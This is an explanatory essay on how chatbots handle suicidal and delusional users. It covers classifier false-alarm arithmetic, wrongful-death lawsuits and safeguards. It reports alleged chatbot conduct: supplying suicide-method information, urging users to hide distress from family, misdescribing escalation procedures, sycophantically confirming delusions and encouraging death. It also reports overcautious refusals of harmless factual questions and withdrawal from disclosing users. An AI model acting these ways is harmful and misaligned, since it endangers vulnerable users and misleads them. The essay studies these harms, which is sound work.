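There are about 21 false alarms for every real one. To make half the alarms real, the developer would need to cut the false ones from 9,995 to 475, which requires a specificity of about 99.95%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only 25 real alarms.

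An automatic response to every such alarm is worthwhile only if the good it does in one real case outweighs the harm it does in 21 false ones. Showing a helpline number probably meets that standard, because it does little harm to people who don't need it, and some of them may know someone who does. Sending the police to someone's home after every alarm would almost certainly do more harm than good.

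Human review is expensive at this rate. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the alarms from a million messages would take about 870 hours. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if each sent only one message a week, OpenAI would need about 26,000 full-time reviewers. They would spend 95% of their time reading the private conversations of people with no sign of suicidal intent.

A second automated check can reduce the number of flagged messages. Suppose a slower, more thorough model checks the whole conversation around each of the 10,470 flagged messages, keeping 90% of the real alarms and dismissing 95% of the false ones. That leaves about 428 real alarms and 500 false ones, so nearly half are real. However, the system now misses about 72 of the original 500 messages instead of 25. The calculation also assumes that the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes, but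 two models trained on similar examples may well make the same ones.

The calculations so far are per message, but a person can send many messages, and each one could trigger a false alarm. If every message carries an independent 1% risk, someone who is not suicidal and sends 50 messages has about a 39% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, the errors would probably cluster, so that a nurse or a crime writer might trigger dozens while most users triggered none. Either way, calling emergency services after a single flag would send them to many people who were in no danger. A person in danger may send several worrying messages, so a system that waits for a pattern can raise fewer false alarms, but it may act too late.

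These problems are part of why companies have people examine cases that automated systems flag. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time, because automated systems may not capture what a user intends. It has not published how many flags its reviewers dismiss.

### When an alarm brings no help

Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025 at age 26. His mother, Karen, was one of the seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI that November. He had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT at length over several months, and his family does not accuse it of overlooking them. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by the family's lawyers, ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out and gave him detailed information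 about a method.

The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT misled him about what would happen if he was in immediate danger. Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o*, an article from a Christian advocacy group, quotes the complaint's account that when he asked what kind of message would lead to human review, ChatGPT told him imminent plans "with specifics". According to Tech Justice Law, he spent hours on the day he died giving ChatGPT those specifics, in what his lawyers call "a clear cry for help", but nobody came.

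OpenAI's description of its policy that month partly supports the family's account. On 26 August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm other people, and that OpenAI might refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not report users to the police for planning to harm themselves, because it considered their conversations with ChatGPT especially private. So if ChatGPT told Enneking that a detailed plan would bring the police, it was wrong, because OpenAI had no such procedure for users planning to harm themselves. But the lawyers' statement that there was "no human review system" is too broad, since OpenAI had one for threats to others.

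A language model can easily make this kind of mistake. Its only information about its developer's procedures comes from its training or instructions, and it has no access to what happens to a conversation after a classifier flags it. When asked how escalation works, it may write a plausible description of how a responsible company would do it. This error would be trivial for most users, but a person who is waiting to be rescued may not call anyone else.

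When Enneking's mother and the other plaintiffs sued, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Information Age's *OpenAI faces lawsuits over ChatGPT suicides*. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-life support. OpenAI's response does not address the allegation about escalation, which no court has tested.

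OpenAI has since changed what it does after an alarm, though more for teenagers than for adults. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. Pring (2025) reported the change under the headline *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*, which could give the impression that it applied to all users.

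OpenAI's policy on contacting police about adult users appears to be much the same as in August 2025. In April 2026 the company said that it notifies law enforcement of an imminent and credible risk to other people. For users at risk of self-harm, it said that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, tells the user to seek emergency help. The company did not mention calling emergency services itself. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a trusted contact. OpenAI may alert that person after a human review, which it aims to finish within an hour, but it warns users that the feature is "not an emergency service".

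Companies have serious reasons to hesitate before calling the police, including privacy, false alarms, and the dangers of involuntary treatment and police violence. Some users would stop speaking frankly if they thought it could bring the police to their door, and the chatbot would lose the chance to direct them to help. A company may also not know where the user is.

Sophie Rottenberg's death shows the danger of relying entirely on the user to seek help. Her mental health began to decline in the autumn of 2024, and she died by suicide that winter, aged 29. Her parents later found that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist persona named Harry. It had encouraged her to get more help, but it could not contact anyone.

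In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a public health expert says that someone who intends to die by suicide needs a person who is trained to assess that risk and can get them into care. Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships with her friends, therapist and parents. She may be right, but some people without a chatbot also tell nobody.

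Short of calling the police, a chatbot can put the user in touch with a helpline, help them write to a friend or alert somebody they chose in advance. It can also tell them truthfully that nobody is reading the conversation and nobody will come unless they call. If ChatGPT had told Enneking this, he would at least have known that he needed to contact someone himself. An honest answer about escalation would also avoid the problem of false alarms, because it does no harm to a user who was only curious.

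### When the chatbot withdraws

A chatbot can recognise that a user is at risk and respond by ending the discussion. It gives a helpline number, says it is sorry the user feels this way and offers nothing further. A developer may regard this as the cautious choice, but it may cut off a user who has finally told someone how they feel.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured one form of this. They wrote scripts for five fictional clients, who each revealed seven known risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, one per message and in a different order. The factors included hopelessness, a previous attempt and a stressful event. Forty-three therapists and trainees reworded the messages, sent them to the model OLMo-2-32b, and recorded whether each reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged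 the user to seek help, named a specific service and invited the user to say more.

The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the user to seek some kind of help, but it named a specific service only 41% of the time. It invited the user to continue in just 14% of its 829 replies, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the user mentioned past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% if the remark came seventh, about a sixth of the chance if it came first.

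Meanwhile, the odds that the model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% for roughly every two messages. So the fall in invitations to talk about it was not simply the result of the model missing the signal.

Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and consider it a hazard in itself. They cite a review which found that asking people about suicide in a clinical setting does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. Someone who chose a chatbot to avoid being judged may also feel judged if it suddenly withdraws, and become less willing to tell anyone else.

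The study doesn't establish that disclosing risk caused the withdrawal. Every message added another risk factor, so the conversation grew longer and more alarming at the same time. Without comparison conversations about something harmless, the study can't rule out that the model issues fewer invitations late in any conversation. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model. It is open, so other researchers can inspect its training data and look for a cause, but commercial chatbots may behave quite differently. In the Raines' account, ChatGPT did nearly the opposite and kept inviting Adam to talk to it and not to his family.

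Specialists disagree on how often a chatbot should invite a suicidal user to keep talking. Peart and colleagues appear to cite the same 14% as a sign that the model encouraged users to continue too often, while Judd and colleagues think it did so too rarely. Judd and colleagues take their standard from therapy, where the person who says "tell me more" can also arrange care. A chatbot that says it may only prolong a conversation that nobody else will see. But a chatbot that only gives a phone number cannot find out why the user won't call it. It would probably do best to keep listening and use the conversation to bring in another person, for instance by asking Daniel which part of telling his sister worries him most.

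Clinicians don't share a single standard either. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some gave more weight to safety and others to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. A developer that trains a model on such ratings has to decide whose approach to follow.

### Why a delusion leaves different signs

Unlike Daniel's messages, Miriam's contain an implausible claim about the world, that a broadcaster is using a weather forecast to communicate with her. A model that has learned how forecasts work can identify the claim as doubtful from a single sentence.

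Daniel writes that he is tired, that his sister is busy, and that he won't need his guitar after this month. All of this may be true, and a model could check each statement against everything it knows and find no error. But the model has to recognize what he intends to do, which he may reveal only through the combination of these remarks.

Delusions are not always easy to detect, however, because people often type false statements to chatbots when they write stories, play games or joke. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company said ChatGPT might take this as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The chatbot could easily tell that the claim was false but might not know whether the user believed it.

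Some delusions are also plausible. A person who believes a colleague is plotting against them may be deluded or may be right, and the chatbot has heard only one side. It can tell little from the claim itself, so it has to look at how the person reasons about it, such as whether any evidence could change their mind.

False alarms are likely to be an even bigger problem for delusions. By OpenAI's estimates, messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania are a fifth as common as messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so fewer than 1% of the same hypothetical classifier's alarms would be real. A user whose unusual claim is true may also be insulted when the chatbot treats it as a symptom, whereas a novelist can ignore an unnecessary helpline number.

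If a chatbot is unsure about Daniel, it can ask him whether he is thinking about suicide. He may lie, but he knows the answer, and being asked lets him know that he can talk about it. There is no equivalent question for Miriam, because she could honestly answer that the messages in the forecast are real.

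## Deaths in which delusion and suicide were joined

Suppose Miriam came to believe that the weather forecast was telling her to die. If a chatbot found that message in the transcript for her, the same reply would confirm her delusion and give her a reason for suicide. The two harms look separate in the original examples because Daniel and Miriam each have only one problem. Some people who died after long conversations with a chatbot seem to have had both.

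One way to examine these deaths is to imagine the person without the false belief and ask how much the chatbot would still have contributed. The chatbot's reply would give Miriam no reason to die if she stopped believing in hidden messages, but accurate answers about methods would be just as dangerous to Daniel if he lost all his mistaken beliefs. The test does not show whether anyone would have lived, and it again relies mostly on untested allegations.

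### A reason to die that depended on the belief

A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in early 2023 after talking for six weeks to Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow, who shared the chat logs with journalists, said he came to think he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. Eliza reportedly encouraged the idea and told him they would live together in paradise.

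Without his belief in the bargain, he would have had nothing to sacrifice himself for. But one of Eliza's reported replies, a question about why he had not killed himself sooner if he wanted to die, would be dangerous to send to any suicidal person, deluded or not. It is also uncertain how firmly he believed in the bargain. Press accounts call his belief a delusion, but there seems to be no public diagnosis, and a very frightened person might only half-believe such a thing.

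Jonathan Gavalas's death best supports treating the two harms as one. Gavalas was 36, lived in Florida, worked in his father's debt relief business and was going through a divorce. He had no documented history of mental health problems, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. In August 2025 he began using Google's Gemini chatbot for shopping, writing and travel plans. He died by suicide on 2 October, and his father, Joel, sued Google the following March.

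In the complaint summarised by Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini's tone changed after his son began speaking to it by voice. It called him its husband and talked as though it could influence events in the real world. According to the lawsuit, as reported in O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (2026), the son came to believe that Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. On 29 September he went there armed to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came. Gemini allegedly gave him more missions over the next few days, then told him that his body had served its purpose and that he could leave it and join Gemini.

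Gavalas worried about his family and said more than once that he had doubts about dying. The complaint alleges that Gemini told him to leave them letters and videos. Hours before his death he wrote that he was terrified. According to WPTV, a Florida television station, the lawsuit alleges that Gemini responded by describing his death as an arrival.

An invitation to join Gemini would have meant little to a man who thought of it as software, so the test removes his main alleged reason for dying. But Gemini is also said to have calmed his fear of death just before his suicide, which is encouragement whatever he believed. The Raines and the Shamblins accuse ChatGPT of similar conduct towards users who had no reported delusion. Gavalas's case contains both harms, and he would probably never have reached that conversation if he hadn't believed Gemini was more than software.

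Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had told him it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". The complaint, quoted in *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026), says that no self-harm detection was triggered and no human intervened. Both could be true, since the model and the self-harm classifier work separately. Google's statement is harder to reconcile with the family's claim that Google designed Gemini to "never break character", unless Gemini broke character and then resumed it.

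These reminders may also do less for a deluded user than for someone like Daniel. A man who believes the chatbot is a conscious being held captive can explain away its reminder that it is only a program, perhaps as something its captors force it to write. If he thinks of his death as a journey to his wife, he may not see what a suicide hotline has to do with him.

In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product-liability claims. Gavalas's side answered in June that those outputs "are not speech at all" (*Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, MLex, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

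### Deaths less directly tied to the belief

Joe Ceccanti, 48, worked at a shelter in Oregon and used ChatGPT to help plan a nature-based sanctuary that he and his wife, Kate Fox, were building. Fox was one of the seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents her, alleges that ChatGPT took on the identity of a conscious being called SEL and praised Ceccanti's theory of time as a monumental achievement. He became convinced that he had broken mathematics and physics, according to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Fox told Futurism that he had no history of psychotic illness.

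Ceccanti lost his job and withdrew from other people. When Fox persuaded him to give up ChatGPT, he stopped abruptly, had a psychiatric breakdown and went into hospital. He improved a little, then returned to the chatbot and abandoned therapy. A friend helped him to stop again. After another crisis he was taken to a behavioural health centre, which released him within hours. He died by suicide soon afterwards, in August 2025.

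The lawyers' summaries describe no conversation between Ceccanti and ChatGPT about suicide. Apart from the delusion, ChatGPT's alleged role was little more than taking up his time and reducing his contact with other people. But the delusion explains less here than in the Gavalas case, because Ceccanti had stopped using ChatGPT by the time he died and nothing in the published account of his beliefs gave him a reason to die. Psychosis can lead to suicide in other ways, such as through terror during an episode or despair at the losses it has caused, but the public accounts don't show whether either applied to him. His early release is also part of the history, and no one alleges that a chatbot was involved in it.

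In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI over an episode he survived. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports his allegation that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The result of the test depends on how the delusions and the encouragement were connected. If ChatGPT presented suicide as part of the delusion, as Gemini allegedly did, its encouragement would lose its meaning without the belief. But bipolar disorder involves both mania, which can bring grandiose delusions, and depression, which can bring suicidal thoughts. A chatbot could therefore confirm a delusion in one month and endorse the same person's despair in another. Those would be separate harms, and correcting the delusion would not address the chatbot's endorsement of despair.

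In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. He thought she was spying on him and trying to poison him. In chats that journalists later examined, ChatGPT accepted much of this and assured him that his risk of being deluded was near zero. Adams's heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). They allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoia and helped direct it at her.

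ChatGPT's alleged part in Adams's death depends entirely on the delusion. Its part in Soelberg's own death is harder to judge. Police reports going back to late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, describe suicide threats and attempts by Soelberg. But he also believed he and the chatbot would be reunited in the afterlife, which may have made death less frightening.

Adams's death is a reason to treat delusion reinforcement as a separate category, because it endangered someone other than the user. A safety test limited to a chatbot's answers to suicidal users would not have measured the danger to her.

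### Applying the test to Setzer and Raine

Whether delusion was part of Sewell Setzer's suicide depends on what "come home" meant to him. If he believed that he would join the character by dying, the invitation drew most of its force from that belief, and his case would resemble Gavalas's. Roose quoted a journal entry that gives this reading some support, in which Setzer described detaching from reality and feeling closer to the character.

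But Setzer could have known that he was talking to software, as Roose reported, and still vaguely hoped for some kind of reunion, as many grieving people do. Or he may have wanted only to hear something loving from the character that mattered most to him. Neither reading involves a delusion. The exchange about his plan that Garcia describes would be harmful whichever reading is correct.

Adam Raine's case is almost unchanged by the test. If he had never believed that only ChatGPT really saw him, the allegations that it gave him information about methods and advised him not to confide in his mother would both remain.

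The test also removes little from Zane Shamblin's case. His parents' lawyers allege that ChatGPT told him his childhood cat was waiting for him on the other side. But they do not suggest he took this literally, and most of the encouragement they describe has nothing to do with an afterlife.

The seven suits filed in November 2025 divide in the same way, going by the lawyers' descriptions. Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, died by suicide, and their lawyers describe no delusion. Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks survived and allege delusions. Only Ceccanti's case, as described, includes both delusion and suicide. Because lawyers chose these cases, the cases can't show how common each kind of harm is, but they do show that either can occur without the other.

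### The argument from a shared cause

There is also a case for grouping the harms that doesn't require a delusion in every death. Girgis points out that a chatbot can strengthen a suicidal thought in the same way as a delusion. On this argument, sycophancy causes both. The claim "No one understands you" is usually false, and a user who accepts it from a chatbot has acquired a distorted belief, much as Miriam has. On this view, a chatbot that facilitates suicide is often reinforcing a despairing user's delusions.

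The plaintiffs in the twelve coordinated suits against OpenAI accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and providing information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They blame its "sycophantic design" and a lack of safety features.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 studies, also connects the two harms. It counts suicidality among "psychosis-related manifestations" and links the harms it found to excessive validation. The review is weak evidence, because its studies include a 2005 experiment on people's long-term relationships with computers and a 2018 study of a wellbeing app. Classifying suicidality under psychosis also assumes the connection that the review would need to demonstrate.

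The argument is strongest on isolation. Madden's lawyers say that when worried relatives and friends asked the police to check on her, ChatGPT told her she didn't have to let the officers in. When Brooks's friends and family noticed his paranoia, ChatGPT allegedly presented their concern as proof that they couldn't follow his ideas. These replies resemble those the Raines describe, although neither Madden nor Brooks is said to have been suicidal. Chatbots would probably be safer for users in all these cases if they stopped presenting themselves as the only one who understands.

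### Three replies

Hopelessness is not usually a delusion in the clinical sense, because it tends to leave room for doubt. Adam Raine seems to have had doubts when he thought of leaving a sign for someone to find. Other people, or a chatbot, can appeal to such doubts. In severe depression, however, some people become immovably certain that they have ruined their families or deserve punishment. Psychiatrists call this psychotic depression and usually treat it with an antipsychotic as well as an antidepressant. For these patients, endorsing hopelessness does reinforce a delusion. But most suicidal people do not have psychotic depression, and calling every despairing thought a delusion would make it harder to identify the patients who need different treatment.

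A chatbot can also give someone a false belief that is not a delusion. On 4 November 2026, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) sets out their claim that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She is alive. If the diagnoses were wrong, believing them would be an ordinary mistake for a child who trusts a computer. Correcting that mistake might have made her less hopeless, but it would not have addressed the alleged help with planning and concealment.

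The second reply concerns information. Lacey's lawyers say that ChatGPT hesitated over his question about a method, then answered once he gave a harmless reason for asking. That answer confirmed no false belief. Calling it sycophantic because it gave him what he asked for would also make it sycophantic to supply a recipe, and a definition that broad would no longer explain why some replies are dangerous. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusional thinking arises when a vulnerable user encounters both sycophancy and hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. A more accurate model should hallucinate less, but its answers about methods could be more dangerous.

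Sycophancy does not easily explain even the Gavalas case, where the two harms are most closely joined. When Gavalas doubted whether he should die, a chatbot that simply agreed with its user would have agreed with the doubt, but Gemini allegedly argued him out of it. That looks more like a model staying consistent with a story it helped write. Brooks's lawyers say he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling him the truth, and it reassured him every time. He may have wanted reassurance, but he was also giving it repeated chances to agree that something was wrong. A defender of the shared-cause argument could plausibly reply that sycophancy started both stories and consistency kept them going, but sycophancy would then be only part of the explanation.

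The last reply is that two harms can share a cause and still be distinct. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and quitting reduces the risk of each, but a doctor who screened only for lung cancer would miss the heart disease. Similarly, less sycophantic chatbots might well reduce both delusion reinforcement and suicide facilitation, but researchers would still need to measure each separately.

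It may also be hard to prove in court that sycophancy caused a particular reply. National Law Review points out that nobody programs a language model's individual outputs. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Plaintiffs who blame a design in general terms do not have to explain each sentence of a reply, which is one reason the shared cause appeals to them.

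### How often the two occur together

Psychosis and suicide overlapped long before chatbots. In 2005 Brian Palmer and colleagues estimated that about 5% of people with schizophrenia die by suicide, usually early in the illness. A 2018 meta-analysis by Rossetos Gournellis and colleagues found that people with psychotic depression had about twice the odds of having attempted suicide as people with non-psychotic depression. So if a chatbot draws in people with psychosis, a good number of them will be suicidal, even if the chatbot never mentions death.

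The best records on chatbots and patients are still the Danish clinical notes used in a February 2026 study by Østergaard's group, reported by Fortune. The group searched 10.7 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 and found its search terms in only 181, which concerned 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, then agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients.

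They sorted the 38 by main problem:

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Seven other categories, including mania and depression | 16 in all, fewer than five in each |

Suicidality has its own row, and the researchers mention patients who had used chatbots to look up suicide methods. This fits the view that the two harms can occur separately. But the study can't show how often they occur together, because the researchers gave each patient only one label. A patient who was both delusional and suicidal would be counted under delusions or suicidality, but not both. Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from describing individual cases, so outsiders can't apply the removal test to them.

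The numbers are too small to establish that delusions are the more common harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and may have been more likely to record chatbot use when a patient's delusion was about the chatbot. A patient who had used a chatbot to look up a suicide method might not have mentioned it. The group also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. Østergaard suspects that many harmful cases went unrecorded, and the same may be true of helpful uses.

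*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, is as cautious about inferring causation from the wider literature as Østergaard's group is about inferring it from its own records.

OpenAI, which has said that its categories overlap, could measure by how much. Its October 2025 estimates allow a rough calculation. If the two were unrelated, the share of users showing both in a given week would be:

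0.15% × 0.07% = 0.000105%, or about 840 of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

The true number is surely higher, given how often psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur together in patients. If it were 100 times higher, 84,000 people would be in serious danger from both harms at once. That is a very large number of people, but only 15% of the 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 7% of the 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Unless the overlap is much greater still, most users in either group would be more like Daniel or Miriam than like Gavalas.

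## What each safeguard acts on and what laws require

A chatbot company rarely knows whether a user's trouble is more like Daniel's, more like Miriam's or a mix of both, so it gives all these users much the same safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its first measures had prioritised acute self-harm and that it planned to extend them to other kinds of distress.

The table shows what each common safeguard can plausibly do about each harm. These are judgements based on the cases and studies described so far, because no trial appears to have compared all these safeguards.

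| Safeguard | Suicide facilitation | Delusion reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing information about methods | Withholds knowledge that could make an attempt easier; leaves secrecy and praise of death untouched | Little effect, unless the delusion leads to a dangerous request |
| Crisis-line referral | Offers a person to talk to, if the user calls | Little effect on a user who doesn't feel in crisis |
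| Ending the conversation | Stops harmful replies, but may abandon someone who has just disclosed | Stops the story growing, until the user starts again elsewhere |
| Moving the conversation to another model | Can produce a safer reply, if a classifier notices the danger | The same, but a happy user may show no distress to notice |
| Break reminders and time limits | Reduce total use, but a dangerous exchange can take minutes | Probably more useful, since delusions tend to grow in long conversations |
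| Age limits and parental alerts | Can protect minors; do nothing for adults | Many known cases involve adults, and alerts mostly look for self-harm |
| Trusted contacts | Bring in a person the user chose, if the user chose one | Little effect without signs of self-harm; the contact may be part of the delusion |
| Training against sycophancy | Reduces agreement with hopelessness and secrecy; leaves factual answers untouched | Reduces confirmation, but a model may still continue a story it helped write |
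| Correcting ungrounded beliefs | Helps with mistakes such as "I'm a burden"; irrelevant to accurate information | Addresses the belief itself, but can backfire if done bluntly |

### Refusals, referrals and rerouting

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions. With GPT-5 it added safe completions, a training method that teaches the model to help as much as it safely can, sometimes with a partial or general answer. A model trained this way could tell Daniel how other people have got through suicidal thoughts and leave out suicide methods. Cruder refusals also block useful answers. Saltz and Leibowicz describe 2025 tests in which Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT would not directly recommend online resources for people with suicidal thoughts.

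A crisis-line referral works only if the user calls. Clinicians often help a suicidal patient write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to put a means of suicide out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. They describe the "warm handoff", in which a clinician connects the patient directly with the next person who will help. In a study they cite from a children's clinic, warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

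Unlike a chatbot, that clinic had mental health services on site. But a chatbot could open a line to a crisis counsellor and help the user write the first message. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote the primer for a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, attended by more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups. Participants thought the warm handoff was still largely unsolved.

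Companies also differ in what happens after the referral. According to the primer, Google's policy in early 2026 was for Gemini to show crisis resources and not continue the conversation when a message was very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's classifier displayed a crisis banner in Claude. ChatGPT gave a sympathetic reply with a referral and sometimes offered grounding exercises, which calm people by directing their attention to their surroundings.

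A company can also continue the conversation on a different model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would send some conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which spend longer working through the context and, in its tests, followed safety rules more consistently. OpenAI reported in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that by October it was sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant to reply faster.

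Either way, a classifier has to detect something first. Daniel might well show distress on a bad night, but Miriam is pleased with her discovery, so a classifier that detects distress could miss her.

### Limits on time and age

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. This should help Miriam more than Daniel, since an hour away gives her a chance to talk to someone who doesn't believe the story. A break reminder would have made no difference to Sewell Setzer's last exchange with the character, because it was short. Stopping altogether can go badly. Joe Ceccanti had a psychiatric breakdown after abruptly giving up ChatGPT, though one case can't show that stopping caused it.

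Character.AI placed the strictest limits on minors. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

If the app judges ages correctly, the ban on minors now prevents any 14-year-old from having the kind of relationship with a character that Setzer had. It also takes away a companion that some teenagers found helpful, and some of them may have moved to another chatbot or lied about their age. The ban doesn't protect adults, and the three deaths in which delusion is best documented, those of Jonathan Gavalas, Ceccanti and Stein-Erik Soelberg, were all deaths of adults.

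OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a more restricted version. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI treats users whose age is uncertain as minors unless they prove their age. Parents who link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over can turn off features such as memory, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts about possible self-harm.

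The child has to agree to the link, so a teenager with something to hide can refuse. The alerts described in October 2025 cover self-harm, not delusions. If Miriam were 15, her parents might not be alerted even if she spent every evening on the forecasts.

### When the right replies conflict

Suppose Daniel and Miriam each write, "Nobody believes how bad this has got." The reply "I believe you, tell me more" suits Daniel, who has finally told someone. But the same reply confirms Miriam's belief that the messages are real and invites her to paste in another transcript.

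Daniel and Miriam both need the chatbot to take their feelings seriously. Daniel also needs it to stay in contact and help him reach another person. Miriam needs it to acknowledge how tiring it must be to watch every forecast so closely, without agreeing that the forecasts are about her. It could tell her once, calmly, that it sees no message in the transcript, then ask how she has been sleeping and who else she has talked to.

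Saltz and Leibowicz write that skilled therapists both acknowledge a patient's pain and gently question distorted thoughts. In their example, a patient feels like a burden and the therapist asks, "can we look at the evidence for that together?" The question suits Daniel because his belief leaves room for doubt. It could go badly with Miriam, who has pages of evidence and would be eager to go through it. Some therapists do examine the evidence for delusions with their patients, but over many sessions and knowing the patient's history.

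The primer has little advice on answering delusions. Better guidance comes from a 2008 study in which Robyn Langlands and colleagues asked clinicians, patients and carers how members of the public should help someone with psychosis. They recommended empathising with the person's feelings without dismissing the beliefs, arguing with them or encouraging any paranoia.

OpenAI described a similar approach for its example of the sleepless user who feels invincible. An updated model would explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before any action. This addresses the immediate danger without arguing about whether anyone can be invincible. OpenAI calls this "grounding the person in reality", which is different from the grounding exercises it offers to people in distress.

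Blunt correction can fail both users. If the chatbot tells Miriam she is delusional, she may decide it is part of the plot, or find another chatbot that agrees with her. If it tells Daniel that of course his family loves him, it may be right, but he may conclude that it hasn't understood and stop explaining.

Refusing to discuss the subject has similar problems. Daniel may conclude that his thoughts are too shocking to mention, while Miriam may take the refusal as proof that the chatbot is hiding something. A reply that gives only a hotline number could feel like a dismissal to Daniel, and Miriam may not see what it has to do with her.

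Advice to talk to someone can also help one user and harm another. Daniel's sister might help him, but Soelberg believed his mother was spying on him. A chatbot that urged him to confide in his family, or alerted them, might have involved the person he feared most. A chatbot should ask whether the user feels safe with a particular person before suggesting them.

If Miriam comes to believe that the forecast is telling her to die, the chatbot should respond first to the danger to her life. It should ask her directly about suicide and help her reach someone immediately, without treating the instruction as real. It doesn't have to change her mind about the forecast before it does this.

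When a chatbot can't tell which problem a user has, it can still acknowledge the user's feelings, ask about sleep and safety, and help the user reach someone they trust. These options are fairly safe, and none requires the chatbot to accept or reject an unusual claim.

### Whom to alert

Trusted contacts and parental alerts involve telling someone else what a user wrote in a conversation that felt private. Supporters can point to Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and Sophie Rottenberg, who each told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts while the people who might have helped apparently knew little or nothing of those conversations. Supporters can also argue that, since clinicians may break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, a company that detects the same danger should not keep it secret.

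But a clinician has training, legal duties and some knowledge of the patient, while a company usually has only a classifier's score and the text of the conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbot users lack the protections that US health privacy law gives patients, and often don't know who may read or keep what they write. Alerts can also be false, and they can make users stop confiding in the chatbot.

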